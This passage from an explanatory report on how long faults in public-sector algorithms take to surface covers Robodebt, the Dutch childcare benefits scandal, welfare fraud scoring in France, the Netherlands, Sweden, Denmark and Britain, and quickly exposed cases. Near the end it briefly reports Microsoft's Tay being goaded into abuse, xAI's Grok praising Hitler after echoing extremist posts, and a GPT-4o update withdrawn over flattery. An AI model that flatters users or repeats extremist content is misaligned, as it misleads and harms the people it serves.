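Officials dismissed complaints about Robodebt, and many wronged people never manage to complain at all. One version of the third explanation is that the detection lag depends on who suffers the harm. People with little money, a poor grasp of the official language or an insecure right to stay in the country are less likely to complain about an error and be believed. If so, the same fault will take longer to surface among them than among well-paid taxpayers.

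### From an error to a successful appeal

A wronged person has to receive and understand a notice, conclude that the agency made the mistake, appeal, and convince a reviewer. The disadvantages a person faces at each step multiply across the whole process.

| | Welfare claimants | Salaried taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the notice | 70% | 95% |
| Of those, blame the agency | 60% | 90% |
| Of those, appeal | 20% | 60% |
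| Of those, convince the reviewer | 50% | 80% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 errors | 42 | 410 |

The groups differ by at most a factor of three on any step, but the taxpayers win nearly ten times as many appeals. If the agency makes 100 errors a month in each group and looks for a common cause once a group has won 40 appeals, it will start looking after one month for the taxpayers and after nearly ten months for the claimants.

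Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, describe three obstacles that people face in dealing with the state, which are learning about a programme, complying with its demands, and coping with the stress and stigma involved. There is fairly strong evidence that confusing letters discourage people from claiming benefits. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the US tax agency to write to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers despite an earlier reminder. About 14% of those who got a complicated letter then claimed, compared with 23% of those who got a simpler one. These letters offered money, and people may respond differently to letters that demand it, but most people in Robodebt's 2015 trial didn't reply to theirs.

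Self-blame is harder to measure. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, argued that people must name an experience as an injury and blame someone else for it before they will claim a remedy. Someone who did make a small mistake on a form may not blame anyone else, because the accusation looks partly true. But Bhargava and Manoli found that letters designed to reduce stigma did not increase claims, so the evidence that shame deters people is weaker than the evidence that confusion does.

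An appeal takes time and may require a lawyer, and a migrant waiting for a residence permit may fear attracting official attention. The compensation scheme for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives some idea of how many valid claims might be lost if people had to appeal. When the scheme refused parents after a quick first check, it offered them a fuller review without requiring an appeal. By March 2026 these reviews had reversed 14,805 refusals, according to figures the government gave the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of the Dutch parliament. Only 92 parents won recognition by formally objecting to the result of the fuller review. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the reviews had already corrected most of the errors, but the scheme would probably have missed many of the 14,805 if those parents had needed to object.

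Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of the scheme, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that 5,286 applicants withdrew after the first refusal. Roughly four in ten of those who continued succeeded. If those who withdrew had equally good cases, more than 2,000 of them would have succeeded had they continued, though people with weak claims were probably more likely to withdraw.

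### The Dutch law and the all-or-nothing rule

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It paid in advance based on the parents' own estimates, did few checks at first, and settled the account later. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020) blamed lawmakers, the tax office and the courts for what followed.

Lawmakers left out a general hardship clause. The Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the country's highest court for many disputes with the government, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused because it wanted the tax office to process payments mechanically, and exceptions would slow it down.

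By law, a parent whose allowance was revised downwards owed the whole amount to be recovered. The tax office took an "all or nothing" approach, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law. Parents who couldn't prove some of the childcare hours or their own share of the cost had to repay the full year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith.

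Suppose a couple's childcare cost €12,000 a year and the allowance covered 90% of it, or €10,800. They had to pay the other €1,200 themselves but had receipts for only €1,100. If the tax office recalculated the allowance on the €11,900 they could account for, the couple would owe €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed the full €10,800, and the office could apply the rule to the previous five years.

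The inquiry concluded that the law had not strictly required the rule. Some parents won in lower courts, but the tax office appealed, and the Council of State upheld the rule until 23 October 2019. Officials and judges therefore share the blame with the people who wrote the law.

### What officials added

In 2013 criminals were found to have claimed Dutch benefits for people who registered in the country and then went home. Under political pressure, the tax office set up an anti-fraud team known as CAF, which assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad" and 20% "good". In a case called CAF 11, the team investigated a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used it, but eventually found no fraud.

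Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how parents already flagged as fraudsters received a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if they owed more than €3,000 in total. Nobody checked whether they had intended anything. Officials made parents with this label repay the whole debt at once instead of in instalments.

This threshold worked against poorer families, because the allowance covered up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes but only a third for those on high incomes. If two families each spent €8,000 on childcare and lost the same receipt, the poorer one would owe €7,680 and the richer one about €2,660, so only the poorer family would exceed the threshold.

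Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019, and the government later found that it was unjustified in 94% of cases. In those cases, officials had not recorded a proper reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. The finding does not prove that these parents were honest.

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. They could complain only through a call centre, and the Venice Commission reports that staff were apparently told from 2013 not to help them. The debts drove families into poverty and bankruptcy, and some lost their homes. Marriages broke down, and the authorities took some children into care.

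### What the risk model did

According to Amnesty International, the tax office introduced its "risk classification model" in 2013. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and gave each new application a risk score. One of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so foreign nationals received higher scores. When an application scored high, the office suspended payments and sent the file to an official, who couldn't see why the score was high.

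The model helped determine who faced the harsh rules, but not how much they owed. A Dutch citizen with a low score could still lose a year's allowance over a missing receipt, and officials suspected the parents in the CAF 11 case because of the agency they used. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families officials investigated without making the investigations any fairer. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

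Selective labels may also have reinforced the model's bias, if officials checked foreign applicants more closely and so recorded more of those applicants' mistakes. The size of this effect is unknown.

### A decade of warnings

The parents and their supporters were not silent, as this list of warnings shows.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Members of parliament | Passed a motion about parents caught up in a case at another childminding agency, De Appelbloesem |
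| August 2013 | Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs | Recovering the full allowance was a severe punishment for parents who didn't know they had done anything wrong |
| From 2014 | CAF 11 parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez | The tax office had stopped allowances without good reason |
| 2016–2017 | Four public advisory bodies | The benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt |
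| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax office | The office should compensate the CAF 11 parents |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman | The office had treated 232 families too harshly and should compensate them |
| From 2018 | Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten | The problem was wider, and ministers had not given parliament the full facts |
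| July 2020 | The Dutch Data Protection Authority | The risk system had used citizenship data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way |
| October 2021 | Amnesty International | The model amounted to racial profiling |

The Council of State changed course more than six years after the Social Affairs warning of August 2013. If the warning counts as recognition, most of the known delay was correction lag, as with Robodebt. The parents' main difficulty was being believed. After the Ombudsman's report, the tax office treated CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems it had already solved. The inquiry also blamed divided responsibility between ministries and fear of the financial and legal consequences.

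Palmen's memo had little effect. Officials left it out of the file and out of briefings prepared for the responsible minister in 2019, and parliament received the full text only in December 2020. Leijten, who sat on the inquiry, told the Tweede Kamer that even the inquiry didn't have the memo until Omtzigt's persistent questions led to its disclosure. The government resigned in January 2021. Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

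The nationality factor had its own detection lag of about seven years, from 2013 to the data protection authority's report. The first steps of detection matter more here than disbelief, because a parent could see a debt but not a risk score or the part that citizenship had played in it.

The CAF 11 parents also had unusual help because González Pérez's husband ran the childminding agency, so she could compare the letters many of its clients had received. A parent elsewhere with the same letter would have found it much harder to tell that the tax office was treating a whole group this way.

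### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Palmen reports that it had awarded them an average of €40,418. A recognised parent receives at least €30,000.

The number of real victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that sources close to the scheme told the newspaper *NRC* that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. The government had counted people as victims if the tax office stopped their allowance without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. The sources said that records showed many of these parents had received such letters, but that ministers stopped staff from using the records. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and were accurate.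 The ministry replied that nobody could know how many awards were wrong without reassessing every file.

If the sources are right, the true figure is below about 24,000. The government had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter, partly because it had refused to believe them before. A record that a letter was sent weakens the claim that the office gave no warning, though it doesn't prove that the parent received or understood the letter.

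Parents who suffered greater losses can apply for more money, and many are still waiting. One route, run by the foundation SGH, was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026. It needed to settle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In written questions titled *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the member of parliament Moinat put the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days.

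The children's claims are at an earlier stage. The government had promised to review the files of all children taken from their homes, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions to the government, notes that a court in The Hague, in a ruling published on 25 November, held the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

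### Fraud findings that nobody read in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment system is a clearer example of people dropping out at the first step. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared what claimants reported with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The claimant then owed the disputed benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

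The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Many claimants first learned of the accusation when the state took part of their wages or seized their tax refunds. By then the deadline for an ordinary appeal had often passed.

MiDAS treated a missing reply as evidence of guilt, so undelivered notices led to more fraud findings. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them. It could have discovered the problem much sooner by phoning a random sample of people who hadn't replied.

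Several claimants and a trade union, the United Auto Workers, sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings later that year, about two years after MiDAS began. The Dutch reversal took far longer. The state first argued that the Michigan claimants had sued too late, but Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from when the state took their money, not from when it issued the notices. The state did not agree to a settlement, of $20 million, until 2022.

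### The British visa-sorting tool

Visa applicants have even less chance of discovering a common fault, because they live in different countries and rarely know one another. From 2015, Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more closely and were more likely to refuse them. The Home Office did not tell applicants their rating. Most people who were refused a visitor visa had no full right of appeal, though they could apply again or try to bring a court case from abroad.

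The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results, because refusals counted against a nationality and led to more red ratings for its applicants. In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process.

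The tool had run for about five years. How much harm it did is uncertain, because the Home Office didn't accept the charity's allegations and the case ended before a judge could rule on them. Some nationalities might have had higher refusal rates for legitimate reasons, but an individual applicant probably couldn't have found out whether they did.

### How Arkansas claimants exposed an error sooner

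Poverty alone does not explain long detection lags. Disabled people on low incomes in Arkansas did not have to wait years for someone to recognise the fault in their care assessments. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some lost many hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

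The people affected noticed almost at once. Johnson and colleagues describe one who wrote to ask the state to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessments, and who found that no official could explain the cut. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, heard similar complaints from many clients and went to court the same year. The litigation revealed that the software did not account for diabetes and had mishandled cerebral palsy.

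Several of the usual obstacles were weaker in Arkansas. A person who needs help getting out of bed will notice when the carer stops coming, even if they don't understand the letter about it. The state hadn't accused anyone of fraud, and people whose condition hadn't improved had little reason to blame themselves for the cut. They could also get a free lawyer.

Legal aid paid for individual cases and also helped lawyers see patterns across them. An office with dozens of clients can see that the same condition keeps leading to the same cut, where a lawyer with one client may see only a bad assessment. The office can then sue to make the state explain the calculation. González Pérez in the Netherlands and the union in Michigan had a similar advantage. In the British case, a charity could challenge the whole sorting system without showing that the system had caused a particular refusal.

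Good legal help seems to have cut the detection lag to months, but correction still took years. Arkansas officials resisted, and the state abandoned the algorithm about three years after introducing it, and only after a state court had invalidated it.

The British Post Office scandal suggests that isolation explains more of the delay than income does. The branch managers ran businesses and were not benefit claimants, but they were as isolated as many of the Dutch parents and waited about 20 years for a court to accept their case. Poor people and migrants are still more likely to be isolated, and less able to pay for help.

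The known cases can't show how much more likely harm to welfare claimants and migrants is to go unrecognised than harm to other groups. Most of these cases came to light because a lawyer, a union or a charity brought the victims together, so errors that affected people without such help are probably missing from them.

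## The view that secrecy is to blame, and Europe's undisclosed welfare fraud scores

The fourth explanation for long lags is that secrecy is mainly to blame, as with the hidden risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. On this view, outsiders would have found the errors much sooner if they had known what to look for.

An agency can keep secret both the existence of a system and how it works. European welfare agencies that score claimants for fraud or overpayment are a good test of which secret matters more, because outsiders eventually learned how several of the systems worked.

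### From past checks to a ranked list

An agency starts with claimants it has already checked. It labels each file by what the check found and trains a model to pick out the characteristics that go with a bad result. The model then scores everyone else.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients every year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model. Rotterdam trained the model on its own past investigations, so the scores could reflect whom inspectors had previously suspected.

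France's family benefits agency, CNAF, largely avoids this problem by training on random checks. Its current model was trained on 12,000 randomly chosen files, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). A file counts as a positive case if the agency overpaid the household by at least €600 in total over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the files.

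CNAF uses logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Raising e to the power of a characteristic's weight gives an odds ratio, the number by which that characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. Suppose a household with no risk factors has a 5% chance of a large overpayment, or odds of 1 to 19. In one of CNAF's two published formulas, receiving more than €250 a month of a top-up for low-paid workers multiplies the odds by 2.7. A child over 19 multiplies them by 1.5, and so do total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month. A household with all three has about six times the odds, or a 24% chance. If the first household earned at least twice the minimum wage, its odds would halve and its chance would fall to 2.6%.

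The agency scores more than 13 million households every month and gives inspectors a list ranked from highest score to lowest. A high score doesn't itself cut anyone's benefit, but it can lead to an inspection in which officials visit the home unannounced, question neighbours and go through bank records.

### France's published system and secret formula

CNAF began scoring claimants in 2010. The system's existence was public from the start, but its formula was secret. The French data protection authority approved the system in March 2010, and a social policy journal published an article about it in 2013. When the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) requested details of how the system worked, it complained that the public documents gave little or no information about the variables or their weights.

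The group had only learned of the algorithm that year, from two collectives that campaign over benefit checks, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CAF*. In late 2022 France's commission on access to official documents backed the release of older versions of the algorithm, and CNAF handed over the code for the models it had used from 2010 until about 2019. The newspaper *Le Monde* asked for the current model in June 2023 and received a version with most variable names replaced by numbers.

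Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes how the two newsrooms tested the second of the retired models. They invented claimants, fixed a few characteristics for each, and varied the rest to find the lowest, highest and average scores. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked while receiving disability benefit averaged 0.66, above the threshold of about 0.6 at which most investigations began. Some rules looked arbitrary. The score fell if a claimant had emailed the agency within the past two months, rose if the last email was three or four months old, and fell again after five months. The timing of that email alone could push someone from 0.52 past the threshold.

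The published analyses appeared about thirteen years after the system began, but CNAF's resistance to La Quadrature accounts for little more than one of those years. Few people outside the agency seem to have pressed for the code during most of the other twelve. Secrecy may have contributed indirectly by giving claimants little reason to ask. A 2016 law requires French agencies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. Forteza challenged the government on whether CNAF was doing so in the parliamentary question *Transparence des algorithmes publics*. Claimants could find out their own scores only through a formal data access request, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*.

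In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CNAF had just replaced the model, and on 15 January it published the new model's code and weights. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of its code in court, as the claimants' reply, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), points out. The claimants still did not have the formula in force when they sued. Solidaires, a union federation in the coalition, expected a hearing that spring.

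The new model leaves out sex, nationality, address and how often people contact the agency, but high scores are still unevenly distributed across groups. In October 2025 CNAF's own statisticians compared the top 5% of scores with all claimants and found that single parents, especially women, and households with a member from outside the European Union were overrepresented in the top 5%. La Quadrature calls this indirect discrimination. CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant, which is surprising because it covered every claimant in 2024.

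The study doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. CNAF's random checks found large overpayments in 42% of households with the highest low-pay top-ups and 11% of those without the top-up, so a model that ranked people accurately would still pick out the working poor. As in the American tax audits, the choice of target strongly affects who is flagged, and a score built to find missed entitlements would produce a different list. CNAF trained its model to find overpayments instead, on the grounds that 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

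### SyRI and Rotterdam

A 2014 Dutch law created System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which let public bodies pool data on work, benefits and taxes and flag people for investigation. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the authorities used it only in areas with many low-income households. People did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them, and the state refused to disclose the risk model even to the court that reviewed the law.

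Civil rights groups and a trade union still won their case in February 2020, when the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation as a violation of the right to private life. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI discriminated, because the court treated the lack of any way to check as part of the violation. This was quicker than obtaining the code, but it left the public with no evidence about whom the system had wrongly flagged. The government did not appeal, but it pursued a broader data-sharing law, which critics called "Super-SyRI" and which the Dutch upper house passed in 2024.

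Rotterdam's model is much better documented. Lighthouse Reports and its partners spent two years sending more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and appealed or argued over refusals in almost all of them. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also provided the list of variables, its evaluations and its data scientists' handbook, and it handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action.

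With the model file, the journalists could alter one characteristic of an invented person and see how the score changed. They concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts who reviewed it said it did little better than picking people at random. The journalists' work produced the fullest public account of such a system, but it can't have shortened the detection lag, because Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, the year the city's own audit office criticised it.

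### What each kind of document can prove

Investigators seldom get everything they ask for, and the kind of document they obtain limits what they can conclude.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of variables | Whether the score uses a trait such as disability | Whether the trait raises or lowers the score |
| Code | The exact weights, if the formula is simple; for a complex model, often only how the agency trained it | How many real people have each combination of traits |
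| Trained model file | The score that any invented person would receive | Whether a high score is a mistake |
| Training data | Whom the agency had checked, and which groups were too small to learn from | How the finished model treats them |
| Results of checks, by group | How often the agency flagged innocent people in each group | Errors among people it never checked, unless it also checked some at random |

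Testing a model on invented people is a weak substitute for testing it on real ones. In the French model, having a child aged 12 to 18 raised the score and being over 34 lowered it. Most parents of teenagers are over 34, so testing the first trait alone would exaggerate its effect on real families. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged this. It also lacked the results by group that would show whether people with high scores made more mistakes.

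CNAF did release overall results. Of more than 700,000 investigations the model had started since 2019, 35% ended with the household repaying money, compared with about 15% of random checks in 2016 and 2017. The years differ, but the French model seems to have found overpayments about twice as often as random checks did, unlike Rotterdam's. In another 17% of cases, the agency owed the household money. CNAF's director confirmed to *Le Monde* that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias.

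### Sweden, Denmark and Britain

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a risk model in 2013 to choose which claims to check for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency refused to tell journalists how the model worked. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead obtained data from the agency's supervisory body on about 6,000 claims checked in 2017. Some of those claims had been chosen at random, so the journalists could compare the people the model flagged with a representative sample. They reported in November 2024 that the model had disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree.

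The supervisor had gathered the data for its own 2018 study, which concluded that the model did not meet the requirement of equal treatment. The agency rejected the analysis. The supervisor had recognised the problem after about five years, but journalists had to rediscover it six years later. The second delay is better evidence that those in charge dismiss warnings than that secrecy is to blame.

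Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, has used a larger collection of models. Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that it had up to 60, including one that looked for people falsely claiming to live alone and another that considered people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty obtained only partial documentation for four of them, and the authority would not provide results by group. The Danish evidence therefore shows what the models looked for, but not how often they were wrong. The programme's existence was public by 2023, when the head of the data-mining unit defended its work to journalists as catching "cheaters".

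Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed in its 2021–22 accounts that it was trialling machine learning to find fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Campaigners at the Public Law Project obtained an internal fairness analysis from February 2024 through a freedom-of-information request, and it became public that December. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had redacted which groups fared worse, and it had not yet tested for bias by race or sex. A few months before the release, it had assured the public that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

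The British request was for the agency's own test rather than its code. Requesting a test is often easier for outsiders, because an internal analysis uses real outcomes that they would struggle to obtain, but it works only if the agency has done the test.

The dates below separate the two kinds of secrecy.

| System | In use from | Existence public | First published evidence on whom it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
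| CNAF, France | 2010 | 2010 | 2023 |
| Försäkringskassan, Sweden | 2013 | 2018 at the latest | 2018 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | 2014 | No risk model disclosed in court |
| Rotterdam | 2017 | 2021 at the latest | 2021–2023 |
| Universal Credit advances, Britain | 2021–22 | 2022 | 2024 |

In France, Britain and the SyRI case, the public could have known about the system within about a year, but knowing that it existed was evidently not enough to expose its faults. Secrecy about how the systems worked better explains the delay, though in France a long period of inattention came first. The table omits systems that nobody has discovered, so it probably understates how much it matters when a system's existence is hidden. La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control* reports that managers at the French health insurance system still resist even minimal transparency about their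 profiling.

### Whether publication helps fraudsters

Agencies defend secrecy by arguing that cheats would use the published criteria to avoid detection. CNAV (2022), the state pension fund, explained to its staff that French law lets people request source code but allows exceptions for computer security and the prevention of offences. According to a memo by the union CGT Finances, CNAF refused to release the newest algorithm, saying fraudsters could design false claims around the targeting criteria. The British department gave a similar reason for blacking out parts of its fairness analysis.

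The strength of this defence depends on whether claimants can change the characteristics being scored. The old French rule about emails was easy to exploit, since a cheat who knew it could have written to the agency every month. A child's age is much harder to fake. Claiming to earn twice the minimum wage would lower the score, but it would also remove most of the benefit the cheat wanted. An agency can make its formula safer to publish by removing from it any behaviour that people can easily change, as CNAF did with contacts in 2026.

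Only 7% of the checks prompted by CNAF's algorithm in 2024 led to a finding of fraud. If the claimants in the other cases knew which declarations most often go wrong, some would presumably make fewer mistakes, so publication could reduce the errors the system exists to find. CNAF's decision to publish the weights of a model in daily use also undermines its earlier claim that doing so would endanger public security. If fraud detection held up over the next few years, that would be stronger evidence against the claim.

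Courts haven't settled how much an agency must disclose. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state argued that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the law too opaque, because neither the judges nor the people affected could check how the system reached its results. That ruling leaves room for partial secrecy, such as letting a court or an independent auditor examine the model in private. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit-scoring company. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person affected may see.

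### Whether people make the final decision

The other defence is that the algorithm only suggests files and a human decides what to do with them. This matters legally because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made the defence harder to use. It ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The French claimants argue that CNAF's score works the same way. They cite minutes of CNAF's ethics committee recording that inspectors check nearly all files in the top 1%, and far fewer lower down.

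The agency's totals suggest how much the ranking matters. The top 1% of 13.8 million households is 138,000 households, and the algorithm prompted 166,000 checks in 2024. If inspectors checked nearly all of the top 1% over the year, those households would account for about four-fifths of the checks. The estimate is rough because the list changes monthly and inspectors wait at least a year before checking the same household again. CNAF replies that inspectors also use other information and plan home visits partly to save on travel, so they can depart from the list.

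Copenhagen took up only 13% of the cases that the Danish data-mining unit flagged, so human review there seems to have been more than a formality. Review was much weaker in the Dutch childcare benefits system, where officials couldn't see the reasons for a high score. Even a careful reviewer can't find the people a model missed, because the list contains only those it flagged.

Random selection would avoid the legal problem, and CNAF (2025) recorded its ethics committee's view that a debate about random selection would be hard to escape. But it would find fewer errors. At the rates given above, 166,000 targeted checks would find about 58,000 households that owed money, while the same number of random checks would find about 25,000.

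### Amsterdam's open test

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system in public. Its Smart Check model was meant to decide which new welfare applications needed a closer look, based on 15 characteristics that did not include gender or nationality. The city described the model in its public register of algorithms, paid for outside reviews, and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the model.

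An early version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers adjusted the weight given to different groups in the training data, and the gap shrank in tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

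Amsterdam found the fault in months, while France took thirteen years, but openness doesn't fully explain the difference. The recipients' council objected to the whole idea of scoring applicants, and did not predict that the bias would change direction. The city discovered the change by measuring results on live cases, with a plan to stop if they were poor. It was also running a small pilot soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had good reason to be cautious. Publishing the model probably made the results harder to ignore, which would help explain why Amsterdam stopped when Försäkringskassan had carried on.

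### A European register with exemptions

Public algorithm registers are meant to spare outsiders the first stage of this work. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. These registers depend on agencies to fill them in. Britain made entries mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but by late November none had published a record under the new rule.

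The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in a European database. These include systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or that help to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Each entry must summarise the authority's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. It need not include the code, the weights or error rates by group, so outsiders could use it to learn what to request but could seldom use it to prove a fault.

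Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a section the public can't see, which would hide a tool like the British visa-sorting system from the people it rates. Welfare agencies may also find ways to avoid the Act's requirements. They could argue that a score used only to select files for checking does not evaluate eligibility. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI suggest that the Act does not cover some uses of logistic regression, the method behind CNAF's model. The Act would almost certainly not cover a fixed rule such as Robodebt's.

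The registration duty has the same disputed start date as the Act's monitoring duties. That date is August 2026 in the Act as passed, but could be as late as December 2027 under the Commission's proposal. The 2024 text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring into compliance any high-risk systems they were already using when the rules took effect, unless they significantly change the design first.

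## The view that failures surface quickly, and cases exposed within days

According to the fifth explanation, serious faults in widely used systems surface almost at once, and Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are famous because delays that long are rare. European welfare agencies scored claimants for years before outsiders could test the results, whereas a popular chatbot has millions of users who see its answers directly and can post them online within seconds.

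### Safety in numbers

The programmer Eric Raymond made a similar argument about open-source software in the 1990s: if enough people look at a program, any bug will be obvious to one of them. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of noticing and reporting a fault, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one user in 100,000 would report a certain fault on any given day, a system with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of receiving a report that day. With a million users, the chance is above 99.99%, and the expected number of reports is about ten.

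The best-known cases may also make failures seem longer than they usually are. A scandal that lasts for years leads to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while a fault that a company fixes in an afternoon may leave no public trace.

The formula gives only the chance of a first signal, and even ten reports are easy to overlook among thousands about other things. If users can't see the fault, *p* is zero, and having more users won't make a signal more likely.

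### Four fast cases

| Case | Release | Public exposure | Withdrawal | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | 23 March 2016 | Within hours | Just after midnight on 24 March | Under a day |
| England's A-level formula | 13 August 2020 | The same day | 17 August | 4 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| xAI's Grok | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. | 8 July | The afternoon of 8 July | About 16 hours |

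Tay was a Twitter chatbot that could learn language from the people who talked to it. Some users coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages. Fortune (2016) reported that Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted, posted a screenshot. According to eWeek, the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets, but screenshots kept circulating.

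xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. After xAI changed the software behind it in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled Grok's written replies the next afternoon. The company later explained that the change had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

### England's A-level formula

In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in every subject. For larger classes it used only the ranking. A formula determined what share of a school's pupils could receive each grade:

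share = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got the grade, and *p* is the share that their earlier exam results would predict. For this year's pupils, *q* is the share predicted in the same way, and *r* is the proportion whose earlier results are on record.

Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got the top grade. Every pupil has earlier results on record, and these predict 12% for this year's pupils and 8% for the recent ones. The formula allows 10 + 12 − 8 = 14%, or seven top grades in a class of 50. The pupil ranked eighth gets a lower grade however good her work was. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade, and its new pupils had similar earlier results to past ones, even an outstanding pupil couldn't get it.

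The formula lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they have more small classes. Pupils protested over the weekend, and on Monday the government let everyone have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

A parliamentary committee warned in July, before the results came out, that the method might disadvantage poorer pupils, and Scotland abandoned a similar system two days before England published its grades. The formula is therefore a better example of fast correction under public pressure than of fast detection.

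### How OpenAI missed the flattery and then caught it

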